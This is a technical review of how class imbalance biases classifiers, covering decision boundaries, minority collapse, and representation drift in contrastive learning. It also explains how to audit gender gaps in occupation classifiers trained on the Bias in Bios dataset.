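| Where the boundary lies | Paralegals found | Attorneys mislabelled | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two means | 69 | 569 | 69% |
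| Where Bayes' rule puts it | 1 | 1 | 95% |

Following the frequencies raises accuracy by 26 points, and the classifier almost never recognises a paralegal. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) calls the extreme case, where the model only ever predicts one class, saturation. It argues that over-predicting the common class may be unavoidable for an accuracy-maximising classifier if the features separate the classes poorly. (Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué write that the overall error grows with imbalance. Their own formulas imply the opposite: in this example it falls from 31% with equal classes to 5%.)

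The gain in accuracy depends on the training data resembling the people the site will serve. A staffing agency where half the members are paralegals would get only about 50% accuracy from the second boundary, against 69% from the first. Tests on *Bias in Bios* won't reveal this, because its training and test sets have the same mix of occupations. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* argues that the model prefers common classes whatever the test data looks like, whereas many researchers blame poor results for rare classes on this kind of mismatch. The example supports the paper's view, since the classifier finds 1 paralegal in 100 even with no mismatch.

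This is arguably unfair even if the label is usually right, because a paralegal's chance of appearing in a search depends on how many attorneys there are, which has nothing to do with her or what she wrote. Nearly all of the errors fall on one occupation, and overall accuracy doesn't show this. But with the boundary halfway, a recruiter who searched for paralegals would get 638 results, 569 of them attorneys, which wouldn't help paralegals much either. At $d = 2$ the choice is less stark. The halfway boundary finds 84 paralegals and mislabels 293 attorneys, while the other boundary finds 32 and mislabels 13, and a site could reasonably choose a boundary in between.

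This choice depends on how bad each error is, so no formula can settle it. Menon and colleagues use the balanced error, which averages the error rates of the classes, so that paralegals as a group count as much as attorneys. A program that always answers "attorney" has a balanced error of 50%, and the best possible rule under this measure does not depend on how common each class is. Balanced error is better than accuracy for detecting neglect of a rare class, but giving every class equal weight is also a value judgement.

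Gender makes the problem worse. According to the counts in *Balancing the Scales*, attorneys outnumber paralegals 8.3 to 1 among women and 75 to 1 among men. A classifier that infers gender from pronouns can increase its accuracy by using the ratio for each gender. With $d = 2$ for both, it would recognise 48% of women paralegals and 12% of men paralegals. It would also mislabel about 2% of women attorneys as paralegals, compared with 0.08% of men attorneys. So a classifier could reproduce the stereotype that women are paralegals and men are attorneys just by maximising accuracy on data in which most paralegals are women.

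### Too few examples to place the boundary

The explanation so far assumes that both bell curves are known exactly. A real classifier has to estimate them from examples, and it has fewer examples of the rare class. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) reports 21,169 attorneys and 1,146 paralegals in the training part of *Bias in Bios*.

With a single feature, 1,146 examples would be plenty. But a typical vector has 768 numbers, and the errors in all of them add up. If each number has a variance of 1, the average of $n$ vectors typically lies about $\sqrt{768/n}$ from the true centre of the class. This distance is 0.19 for attorneys and 0.82 for paralegals, and 0.82 is not much less than the distances between the two classes in the example. A classifier head works from the same examples and has a similar limit, although it doesn't compute class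 averages.

*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) shows that such errors hurt the rare class more than the common one. When there are nearly as many features as examples, a head can often separate the training examples perfectly by fitting coincidences. Standard methods look for the boundary with the widest gap on either side. Fitting coincidences in a few rare examples uses less of the head's flexibility than fitting them in many common ones, so the boundary ends up too close to the rare class. The coincidences disappear on new data, and many members of the rare class fall on the wrong side.

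In simulations with 100 examples and 200 features, the error rate for the rare class climbed towards 100% as its share shrank, while the error rate for the common class fell towards zero. The researchers also tested small classifiers trained on the output of a network whose weights stay fixed, a common way to build a classifier with little computation. In one test, the language model BERT turned film reviews into vectors, and negative reviews made up only 2% of the training data. The error rate on new examples was again higher for the rare class. A classifier can therefore fit its training data perfectly and still fail on the rare class, so an auditor needs to test it on examples that the developer held back from training.

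Collecting ten times as many biographies in the same proportions would reduce estimation error, but the frequency ratio would still be 18.5 to 1 and the most accurate boundary would not move. Lyu and colleagues also identify a middle range of difficulty in which an unadjusted head misses nearly all of a very rare class, although a shifted boundary would find nearly all of it. Shifting the boundary does not help if the classes overlap too much.

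### Minority collapse

Unequal class frequencies can also distort a classifier's final layer so that it can no longer tell rare classes apart. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021), Fang, He and colleagues predicted this effect from a simplified network and then found it in real ones.

Their layer-peeled model keeps the head and discards everything beneath it. Instead of computing a vector from each input, the model treats the vector $h_{k,i}$ of the $i$-th example in class $k$ as a free choice. It then looks for the vectors and head weights $w_k$ that minimise the training loss $\mathcal{L}$, with limits on their average squared length:

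$$\min_{W,H}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\mathcal{L}(Wh_{k,i},k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \|w_k\|^2 \le E_W,\quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i\|h_{k,i}\|^2 \le E_H$$

The simplification is reasonable if the lower layers are flexible enough to produce almost any vectors, as those of large networks roughly are.

When all $K$ classes have the same number of examples, the solution is symmetric. All the vectors of a class coincide, and the head's weights for that class point in the same direction. The angle between any two classes has a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, which is 120 degrees for three classes. No arrangement keeps the classes further apart. Researchers call this neural collapse, a confusing name here because the classes don't merge with each other.

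The symmetry breaks when classes differ in size. Fang and colleagues gave some classes $R$ times as many examples as the others and solved the model numerically. As $R$ grew, the head's weight vectors for the rare classes moved closer together, and beyond a threshold they became identical, an effect called minority collapse. For any input, the network then gives all the rare classes the same score. The common classes contribute most of the loss, so when the head's weights are limited, separating the common classes reduces the loss more than separating the rare ones.

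The experiments tested two families of image networks, VGG and ResNet, on two standard sets of small pictures with ten classes each. The rare classes' weight vectors did merge once $R$ was large enough, though for one ResNet with seven common classes this took a ratio of 3,000 on one dataset and 5,000 on the other. In another experiment, more relevant to an auditor, the researchers kept five or six examples of each rare class and compared networks trained on equally few examples of the common classes with networks trained on 1,000 times as many. The extra common examples made the networks worse at recognizing the rare classes. In one case the network got 66% of all test pictures right but only 5.5% of those from rare classes. Estimation error alone can't explain the decline, because the number of rare examples stayed the same.

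The threshold depends heavily on how engineers train the network. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, worked it out for a closely related model with $K_A$ common classes and $K_B$ rare ones, each rare class having $n_B$ examples:

$$R \ge \frac{1}{K_A}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda\sqrt{n_B}} - K_B\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty that training places on large weights and vectors. With five common and five rare classes, 100 examples per rare class and $\lambda = 0.005$, the threshold is 3, and an experiment with a ResNet confirmed this. If the penalty is ten times weaker, the threshold rises to 39. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) points out that without a penalty the rare classes do not merge at any finite ratio, and that when the penalty was small, the original experiments needed ratios above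 1,000 to make them merge.

Minority collapse is therefore a poor explanation for classifiers mistaking paralegals for attorneys. It merges rare classes with one another, so it would make a classifier confuse paralegals with rappers or interior designers. The most extreme ratio in *Bias in Bios* is 84 to 1, between professors and rappers, and whether that is enough to cause collapse depends on the penalty. Even below the threshold for collapse, Fang and colleagues found smaller angles between rare classes than between common ones, which anyone with access to the head's weights can check. Maity and colleagues report a different effect in contrastive learning (training that pulls the vectors of similar inputs together and pushes others apart), where a rare class's vectors move towards those of a similar common class.

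Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* that the symmetric arrangement returns, however unequal the class sizes, if training averages the loss within each class before averaging across classes. The usual practice of giving every example the same weight is therefore what breaks the symmetry.

### Large pretrained models

Most developers now start from a large model that someone else has trained on vast and varied data. This should help, because better vectors put more distance between similar occupations. In the bell-curve example, raising $d$ to 4 would make the effect of frequency much smaller but wouldn't remove it. The model would recognise 90% of paralegals at a ratio of 18.5 to 1, compared with 98% at equal frequencies.

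Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, using CLIP, a model that learned from pictures and their captions. Without further training, CLIP correctly labelled 45.5% of scene photographs from the dataset's rare classes and 36.6% from its common ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the unbalanced photographs introduced a strong bias towards the common classes. A correction for class frequency removed most of this bias but hardly changed the vectors. On a second dataset, labelling pictures by their nearest neighbours instead of using the head gave 66.1% accuracy on rare classes before the correction and 66.4% after, so most of the bias from fine-tuning was evidently in the head.

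The researchers also found a second bias, against classes that were rare in CLIP's pretraining data, and the same correction during fine-tuning did not remove it. Performance was worst on classes that were rare in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data. This is a problem for auditors, who can count the paralegals in a developer's own dataset but can rarely inspect the pretraining data.

Language models show similar problems. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on labels in their real-world proportions tend to do worse on the scarce labels. In *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025), models trained on yes-or-no tasks with only 4% to 12% "yes" answers usually reached very high accuracy but a low AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The low AUC shows that the models also ranked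 the cases poorly, which moving the decision boundary can't fix. The paper attributes this to the models having too many parameters for the data, which is a form of estimation error.

Minority collapse is less certain to carry over to language models. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) cites measurements in which language models' vectors only partly shrink to one point per class, and argues that the information in language prevents them from shrinking completely. The theory of the symmetric arrangement and its breakdown therefore fits image classifiers better than language models.

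A developer can also skip training and put a few labelled examples in the prompt, but how often each class appears among them can still affect the output. *BiasICL* (2025) gave models that read both images and text a fixed number of medical examples and varied how many were positive. The share of "positive" answers rose almost linearly with the number of positive examples. Those models, among them Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, and newer ones may be less affected. If a recruiting site labels biographies this way, the auditor should still count how many examples in the prompt are paralegals.

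## How scarcity pulls a class's learned representation towards a similar class

Maity and colleagues report that, in models trained by contrastive learning, the representation of a rare class can drift towards that of a similar common class. The drift begins while the model is still learning to turn inputs into vectors, before it has a classifier head.

### How contrastive learning works

Contrastive learning trains a network on inputs that nobody has labelled. SimCLR, a popular version for images, repeats four steps:

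1. Take a batch of photographs, often several hundred.
2. Make two altered copies of each one, for example by cropping it, flipping it and changing its colours.
3. Turn every copy into a vector.
4. Adjust the network so that two copies of the same photograph get more similar vectors and copies of different photographs get less similar ones.

Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, set out the usual vocabulary. The copy under consideration is the anchor, its twin is the positive sample, and the copies of other photographs are the negative samples. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, write out the most common loss, InfoNCE. Let $s^+$ be the similarity between the anchor's vector and the positive's, and $s^-_j$ its similarity to the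 $j$-th negative. For one anchor the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s^-_j/\tau}}$$

The engineer chooses the temperature $\tau$. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5, the positive has a similarity of 0.9, and the two negatives have similarities of 0.7 and 0.1. The fraction is then 0.53 and the loss is 0.63. If the network moves the closer negative from 0.7 to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.34. Training pushes each negative away in proportion to its share of the denominator, so before that move it pushes the closer one more than three times as hard as the other. A lower temperature would concentrate the push even more on the closest negatives.

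The method needs no labels because it keeps track of which copies came from the same photograph. The drawback is that it ignores classes, so some of an automobile's negatives will be other automobiles, and the loss pushes those away too. Automobiles end up near one another only because the network finds features they share. If trucks share most of those features, nothing in the loss specifically keeps trucks apart from automobiles. Developers usually add labels afterwards, when they train a head on the finished vectors.

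For text, SimCSE feeds the same sentence through the network twice, switching off a different random set of internal values each time, and treats the two results as a positive pair. SimSiam, another image method, uses no negatives. A network trained only to match positives could succeed by giving every input the same vector. SimSiam prevents this by passing one image copy's vector through a small extra network and holding the other copy's vector fixed during each update.

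### Cutting one class to 1%

To test the effect of scarcity, Maity and colleagues used CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes with 5,000 training pictures each. They cut one class to 50 pictures, 1% of the original, and trained a network on the result. They compared this network with one trained on the full, balanced set, and repeated the experiment for each class.

Their measure is a ratio called RH, for "representation harm". To calculate it, take every possible pair of pictures with one from class $l$ and one from class $m$, and average the cosine distances between their vectors:

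$$D(l,m;f) = \frac{1}{n_l n_m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_l}\sum_{j=1}^{n_m}\Big\{1-\cos\big(f(x_{l,i}),\,f(x_{m,j})\big)\Big\}$$

Here $f$ is the network, and $n_l$ and $n_m$ are the numbers of pictures. Then divide the average for the network trained with class $k$ cut, $f_k$, by the average for the balanced network:

$$RH(l,m;k)=\frac{D(l,m;f_k)}{D(l,m;f_{\text{bal}})}$$

For example, two automobiles and two trucks make four pairs. If their distances are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 in the balanced network, the average is 0.8. If the distances fall to 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 after the cut, the average is 0.6 and RH is 0.75. A value below 1 means the two classes have moved closer together.

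The table gives the ratios for the three pairs that the paper singles out as similar. It reports only one SimSiam ratio for each of the last two pairs.

| Pair | SimCLR, first class cut | SimCLR, second class cut | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile and truck | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 and 0.88 |
| Airplane and ship | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Deer and horse | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The SimCLR figures are averages over ten repetitions and vary by about 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On a two-dimensional map of the vectors, the scarce automobiles also appear among the trucks.

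A ratio of 0.78 means that the average distance fell by 22%, which leaves the two classes far from merged. The ratio doesn't measure how much they overlap, because that also depends on how widely each class is spread. Two tight clusters could move 22% closer and still be easy to separate. If cutting a class's examples drew all the vectors together, RH would fall for every pair, so low ratios are better evidence of a pull towards a similar class when unrelated pairs have higher ones. This is true of the six classes in the paper's main comparison, where automobiles and trucks have the two lowest values.

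The network apparently groups pictures by whatever they share, relevant or not. The paper attributes the closeness of airplanes and ships to their blue backgrounds, sky in one case and water in the other, and that of deer and horses partly to green ones. If the same happens with biographies, a rare occupation could drift towards one whose members write in a similar style, even if the jobs have little in common.

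### Group size and connectivity

To show that this isn't specific to CIFAR10, Maity and colleagues analysed a simplified version of contrastive learning. They treat samples as nodes in a network and link two nodes if they are copies of the same picture or of similar pictures. They generate the links with a stochastic block model, a standard way to generate random networks. Each sample belongs to block $k$, which represents a class, with probability $\pi_k$, and a sample from block $k$ is linked to one from block $l$ with probability $\alpha_{kl}$. The $\pi$s control how large the classes are, and the $\alpha$s how similar they are.

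The theorem says that as the number of samples grows without limit, all members of a block get the same vector, $h_k$. These vectors have length one and minimise

$$-\sum_{k}\pi_k\,\frac{\sum_{l}\pi_l\,\alpha_{kl}\,h_k^\top h_l/\tau}{\sum_{l}\pi_l\,\alpha_{kl}}\;+\;\sum_{k}\pi_k\log\sum_{l}\pi_l\,e^{h_k^\top h_l/\tau}$$

The first term pulls linked blocks together and the second pushes all blocks apart. The weight of the pull on block $k$ towards block $l$ is $\pi_l\alpha_{kl}$, the size of block $l$ times its connectivity to block $k$, divided by the total over all blocks.

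Suppose there are three equal blocks. Two samples in the same block link with probability 0.8, and a sample in the first block links to one in the second with probability 0.4. A third of the pull on the first block is then towards the second, and the rest is towards its own members. If the first block shrinks to 1% of the data and the other two split the rest evenly, its members still link to each other with probability 0.8, but there are so few of them that 96% of the pull is towards the second block.

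The pull alone doesn't determine whether the two blocks merge. If they link with a probability of only 0.1, the share still rises from 11% to 86%, yet weakly linked blocks can stay apart. The push resists a merger, and the larger block's samples have too few links to the smaller block to do much to overcome it.

The researchers also simulated three blocks, with links between the first two only, and reduced the first from 64 samples to 16 and then 4:

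| Samples in the first block | Cosine between blocks 1 and 2 | Cosine between blocks 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.52 | −0.87 |
| 16 | 0.70 | −0.99 |
| 4 | 0.83 | −1.00 |

The small block moves steadily towards the one it resembles. The two large blocks, meanwhile, move apart until they point in opposite directions. The distance between the first two blocks falls from 0.48 to 0.30 and then 0.17, which gives RH values of about 0.63 and 0.35. (The paper prints 0.48 for the first of these, which looks like a slip, since 0.48 is the starting distance.)

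In the solution to the large-sample formula for a similar set-up, the first two blocks had identical vectors when the connectivity was 0.4 and the first block made up less than about 1.6% of the data. The vectors never became identical with a connectivity of 0.1, however rare the first block was. Paralegals make up about 0.45% of *Bias in Bios*, which is below the 1.6% threshold, but the threshold depends on the number of blocks and the other settings, so we can infer little from it about a real dataset.

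The paper suggests CIFAR10's dog class as a real case of weak connectivity, since it suffered least in later classification when its examples were scarce. This is surprising because CIFAR10 also contains cats, which resemble dogs.

### What the theory assumes away

Like the layer-peeled model, the analysis ignores the network's design and training and assumes that any sample can have any vector. It compares every sample with every other, whereas SimCLR compares samples only within a batch. It also assumes that all members of a block are equally likely to be linked to another block, although a pickup is surely more like a truck than a sports car is. Finally, the analysis depends on the push term, which SimSiam lacks. SimSiam showed much the same drift in the experiment, so the cause is probably broader than this particular loss.

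The theory's most important assumption is that two classes, such as automobiles and trucks, are linked if copies of their photographs can look alike. In SimCLR, an automobile and a truck never form a positive pair, because both copies in a pair come from the same photograph. But a close crop of an automobile's wheel might be hard to tell from a crop of a truck's, so the theory treats the two classes as linked.

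Nguyen and colleagues assume instead that positive pairs always belong to the same class. They consider one large class and several small classes of equal size. Once the large class makes up about 93% of the data, the small classes all share a single vector, which points in the opposite direction to the large class's vector. This is the same minority collapse, but without a classifier head. Whether a rare class merges with a common class or with other rare ones therefore depends on whether positive pairs link different classes.

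The CIFAR10 results fit the account with links, since the learned representation of automobiles moved towards that of trucks when automobiles were scarce. But the researchers cut only one class at a time, so automobiles had no second rare class to merge with. Both effects could occur in a dataset like *Bias in Bios*, which has many rare occupations.

Liao and colleagues study how individual neurons change during training, which the block model leaves out. They use a simplified one-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and train it on artificial data in which some features are rarer than others. Neurons learn each feature with a strength roughly proportional to its frequency, so if one feature is a tenth as common as another, they learn it about a tenth as strongly. When some features are rare, fewer neurons also end up responding to a single feature, and more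 respond to a mixture.

This suggests another way the same drift could happen. If automobile examples are scarce, the network may learn what automobiles share with trucks, such as wheels and windscreens, much better than what sets them apart. The automobile vectors would then mostly represent the shared features. The paper doesn't measure distances between classes, though, so this is only a plausible reading of its result.

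### Why the same training can still withstand imbalance better

An earlier finding seems to suggest the opposite. *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (Liu, HaoChen and colleagues, 2021) compared networks trained with labels (supervised learning) with networks that learned from unlabelled pictures (self-supervised learning, which includes contrastive learning). The self-supervised networks were trained with SimSiam on CIFAR10 and with MoCo v2, a contrastive method, on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

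For each method they trained one network on balanced data and another on the same number of pictures in unequal classes. At the extreme, the rarest class had 1% as many pictures as the commonest in CIFAR10 and 0.25% in ImageNet. They then discarded any existing head, trained a new one on balanced data and measured its accuracy. If $A(n,1)$ is the accuracy after balanced training on $n$ pictures and $A(n,r)$ the accuracy when the rarest class is $r$ times the size of the commonest, the relative gap is

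$$\Delta(n,r)=\frac{A(n,1)-A(n,r)}{A(n,1)}$$

A fall from 80% to 72%, for example, is a relative gap of 10%. The gap was smaller for self-supervised networks in every configuration tested.

Their explanation is that labels narrow what a network learns. For example, two common classes might differ in shape, while a rare class stands out only by its colour. The common classes also come in several colours, but colour doesn't help to tell them apart. A supervised network therefore learns shape but not colour from the common classes. It then has to learn the rare class from a handful of examples, and mostly memorises incidental details of them. A self-supervised network trains without labels, so it learns both features from the common classes and can use colour to recognise the rare one. The researchers proved this for a simple mathematical version of the example, with three classes and linear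 networks.

*A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) proposes a training method that fits this explanation. It trains on both classes but uses labels only for the rare one, partly to stop the common class's vectors from bunching up.

The two findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues ask whether imbalance damages self-supervised networks less than supervised ones, while Maity and colleagues ask whether it damages self-supervised networks at all. Maity and colleagues accept the earlier result.

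The measurements also differ, because overall accuracy can obscure a drop in accuracy for a single class. If a network gets 90% right in each of ten equal classes and then drops to 80% on automobiles alone, overall accuracy falls by one point, a relative gap of about 1%. The distance between two classes' representations can also shrink without reducing accuracy, as long as the classes still don't overlap.

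Borrowed features may produce both results. A network trained on 5,000 trucks and 50 automobiles can represent automobiles quite well with features it learned from trucks. Those features help a new head tell automobiles from deer, but they also place automobiles close to trucks. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A test could measure accuracy and distance for each pair of classes in the same networks.

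Self-supervised training can still be the worse choice for a small dataset, despite its robustness to imbalance. In *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning*, Espis, Marzi and Diciotti (2025) trained both kinds of network on four sets of medical images, three of which had only about 800 to 1,200 training images. Supervised training usually gave better results on the small sets, even when only some of the images had labels. Their self-supervised methods used no negatives, so the comparison is weaker evidence about SimCLR, which does use them.

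### Newer image models

Several newer studies confirm that imbalance harms contrastive training. Hoang, Lee and Kang (2025), in *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset*, trained SimCLR on balanced and unbalanced selections of equal size from CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which has 100 classes. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) reports the same comparison for about 116,000 pictures from ImageNet. The last column gives the relative gap calculated from each study's scores.

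| Dataset | Balanced | Unbalanced | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11% |
| CIFAR100 | 48.4 | 47.7 | 2% |
| ImageNet selection | 20.8 | 13.7 | 34% |

The averages again hide differences between classes. In CIFAR10, the rarest classes lost 12 points and the most common lost 3. In CIFAR100, the rarest lost less than 2 points while the most common gained about 2.5, which is partly why the overall score hardly changed. These scores don't show whether the rare classes drifted towards similar ones or just became harder to recognise.

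Training in batches causes some of the damage. *IConE* (2026) points out that small batches often contain no examples of a rare class, so the network gets little continuous signal to keep that class distinct. In the CIFAR10 experiment with 50 automobiles, one picture in 901 shows an automobile, so about 93% of batches of 64 would contain none.

Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026), in *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*, tried to remove this part of the problem. Their method periodically computes a target vector for each image from the whole dataset and trains on those targets, regardless of what else is in the batch. On medical images with some classes made artificially rare, it raised the true positive rate for those classes by more than 10 percentage points compared with SimCLR. Larger batches or dataset-wide targets can reduce the harm but not remove its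 cause, because common classes supply most of the data and so are favoured even by an exact calculation over the whole dataset.

### Models trained on web-scale data

CLIP also trains contrastively, with a picture and its own caption as the positive pair and the other captions in the batch as the negatives. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) examined 41 published models trained on between 12 million and 2.5 billion picture-caption pairs. It estimated how often each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes appeared in the captions and compared that frequency with each model's accuracy on the class.

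A class's frequency in the training data predicted accuracy less well for CLIP than for supervised networks, and the link weakened further as CLIP's training data grew. In a dataset of 15 million image-text pairs, 29 classes each appeared fewer than ten times, yet the model trained on it classified at least half the test pictures correctly for 12 of them.

Part of the reason is that a batch can leave out many classes, which helps here. In one of their experiments, a batch of 1,024 pairs contained only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so when a rare class appeared, many of its common competitors were absent and couldn't dominate it. The researchers got a similar benefit in supervised training by leaving out a random selection of the possible labels at each step. A rare class can still be hurt when it is the one left out.

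The errors that remain at scale partly resemble the CIFAR10 result. In smaller models, the classes with poor accuracy were hard to distinguish from most other classes. In models trained on 400 million pairs or more, they were too close only to a few nearest neighbours and well separated from nearly all other classes. The block model predicts this kind of confusion, but rarity doesn't seem to be its main cause. Class frequency was only weakly related to how far apart the classes' image vectors were. Among the text vectors, common classes were packed more tightly than rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect if scarcity drew classes together. Some of the confusion comes from ImageNet itself, which has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

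The largest models still did worse on rare classes on average, and frequency mattered more for specialised material, such as species of birds and flowers or satellite pictures. When the researchers trained CLIP from scratch on about 450,000 pictures, with some classes reduced to a single example, it failed on those classes too. They did not compare a model with an otherwise identical one trained on balanced data, as RH requires, so their results can't rule out a drift caused by scarcity. The drift is therefore well supported in small, controlled image experiments but unproven at web scale.

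There is less evidence on text, although text matters more for a recruiting site. Maity and colleagues trained BERT with SimCSE on the *Bias in Bios* biographies and found some suspicious distances between occupations. But the dataset is too unbalanced for them to build a balanced version, so they couldn't calculate RH or show that scarcity caused those distances. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test for the drift in newer text-embedding models, which turn whole documents into vectors. The reassuring averages from ImageNet may not apply to occupations such as paralegal and attorney, which are specialised and easily confused, more like bird species than like cats and trucks.

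## Measuring allocation harm in occupation classifiers

Job seekers lose opportunities because of the labels a classifier gives them, whatever happened to the vectors beforehand. An auditor can therefore look for allocation harm in the outputs alone, in three steps:

1. Compute the true positive rate for each occupation.
2. Compute the rate separately for each group within the occupation, such as women and men. The difference between their rates is the gender gap.
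3. Read the full confusion matrix, overall and for each group, to see which labels the missed people got instead.

### Where the labels and genders come from

Maria De-Arteaga and eight colleagues built the *Bias in Bios* dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched 16 crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that began with a name and a job title from a US government list, in a phrase such as "is a registered nurse". They kept 28 frequent occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 biographies with a median length of 72 words. A quarter of these, 99,335, form the test set. The team released code for rebuilding the dataset, and later copies differ slightly in size. LabHC's public copy, for example, has about 396,000 biographies.

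The researchers took each label from the opening sentence and then deleted that sentence, so the classifier has to infer the occupation from the rest. A classifier on a real recruiting site could usually read a phrase like "is a paralegal", so the dataset is better for comparing occupations and groups than for predicting how many errors a product would make.

The opening sentence can also be a poor guide to what someone does. One biography in *Bias in Bios* describes a woman with a degree in English and journalism who works as the office administrator at her church. Her label is "journalist", so a classifier that chose any other occupation would be marked wrong.

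The gender labels come from the pronouns in the biographies. These pronouns probably match how people identify, since people often write their own biographies in the third person, but the researchers couldn't confirm who wrote each biography.

The people in the dataset are not a random sample of the workforce. Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set, but they were 20% of employed surgeons in the US in 2023, according to labour statistics quoted in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024). The later date of those statistics may explain some of the difference.

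### From 14.6% to 11.6% of surgeons

The team trained three kinds of classifier. The simplest, a bag of words, records only which words occur in a biography. The word-embedding classifier averages the vectors of those words. The third, a recurrent neural network, processes the words in order and learns how much weight to give each one.

The bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the men who were surgeons and 54.5% of the women, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Women's share of the correctly identified surgeons was therefore

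$$\frac{0.146 \times 0.545}{0.146 \times 0.545 + 0.854 \times 0.71} = \frac{0.0796}{0.6859} \approx 11.6\%$$

In a group of 1,000 surgeons, the classifier would find about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men. The general rule is

$$\frac{\text{women found}}{\text{men found}} = \frac{\text{women}}{\text{men}} \times \frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{women}}}{\text{TPR}_{\text{men}}}$$

A group that is already small in an occupation makes up an even smaller share of the people the classifier finds, which the researchers call compounding the imbalance. The size of this effect depends on the ratio of the two rates, not the gap between them. Rates of 54.5% for women and 71% for men multiply the ratio of women to men by 0.77. Rates of 10% and 26.5% have the same gap but multiply it by 0.38, so an auditor should report both rates as well as the gap.

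A recruiter's search for surgeons would also return people wrongly labeled as surgeons, so women's share of the results may differ from 11.6%. A gap also doesn't show by itself that the loss is unfair. The researchers appeal to a principle from political philosophy that people should not act on the results of past injustices in ways that make those injustices worse. This applies to surgeons if past discrimination partly explains why so few are women, which is plausible, but the dataset can't show it.

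As with surgeons, the bag-of-words classifier tended to be worse at recognising women in occupations with few women, and men in occupations with few men. The table gives the correlation, across the 28 occupations, between women's share of an occupation and the recognition gap in their favour. The last column is for a separate test, described below.

| Classifier | Correlation with gender words | Correlation without them | Labels that change when gender words are swapped |
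|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

A correlation describes the pattern of the gaps and not their size. If every gap halved, the correlation would stay the same.

### Swapping gender words

To isolate the effect of words like "she" and "Mr", the researchers deleted first names from the test biographies, swapped the other gender words for their opposites and ran the classifiers again. The method resembles an experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, varying only the names. The word-embedding classifier changed about one label in eight, whereas a classifier that ignored gender words would have changed none.

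The test measures how gender words affect the classifier's prediction, but not what the classifier would have predicted if the same person had a different gender, because that person's biography might then differ in other ways too.

The researchers then looked for people who were mislabelled with their original gender words but labelled correctly after the swap. Among men, the most affected pair was paralegal and attorney. The bag-of-words classifier labelled some male paralegals "attorney", but labelled them correctly once their biographies said "she". Similarly, it mislabelled some male interior designers as architects. Among women, it mislabelled some rappers as models, pastors as teachers, and surgeons as professors or physicians.

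The paper defines the published percentages, 7.1% for the men who were paralegals and 14.7% for the women rappers, as shares of the people whose label the swap corrects. But on that definition, each occupation's percentages would have to add up to 100% across the 27 possible wrong labels, and the largest published values are too small for that. They make more sense as shares of everyone of that gender in the occupation. *Balancing the Scales* counts 136 women rappers in the dataset, so a quarter of it would contain 34, and 14.7% is 5 out of 34. Likewise, 7.1% is 5 out of 70, close to the number of men who are paralegals in the test set. If this reading is right, the most striking entry in each list depends on about five people.

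### What removing gender words fixes

*Bias in Bios* tested the effect of deleting the gender words before training. This shrank the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly the same. But some occupations still had large gaps, and the correlations fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

The remaining text still carries information about gender. The team took 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations, deleted the gender words and trained new classifiers to predict each person's gender. The classifiers were right 65.5% of the time with a bag of words and 68.2% with a recurrent network, compared with 50% for random guessing. Words that helped predict gender included "women", "husband" and "mother". The occupation classifier also gave the word "women" more weight when the text had no pronouns. Deleting every word that correlates with gender wasn't practical, because so many do to some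 degree.

The researchers also found that a network trained without pronouns gave a lot of attention to "she" when the word appeared in a test biography. The word vectors the network started from already contained information about "she". Developers who delete gender words from the training data therefore also have to delete them from the biographies they later classify.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, searched BERT's vocabulary for words whose vectors lay close to "he" or "she", deleted the 75 closest from the biographies and fine-tuned the model on what was left. The gap shrank in every occupation. They also found that women's share of each occupation in the fine-tuning data affected the gaps more than the associations BERT had learned in pretraining. Part of their evidence for this is weak, because it compares two regression coefficients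 with different units. Their more persuasive evidence is that adding random noise to BERT's word vectors before fine-tuning left the gaps much the same.

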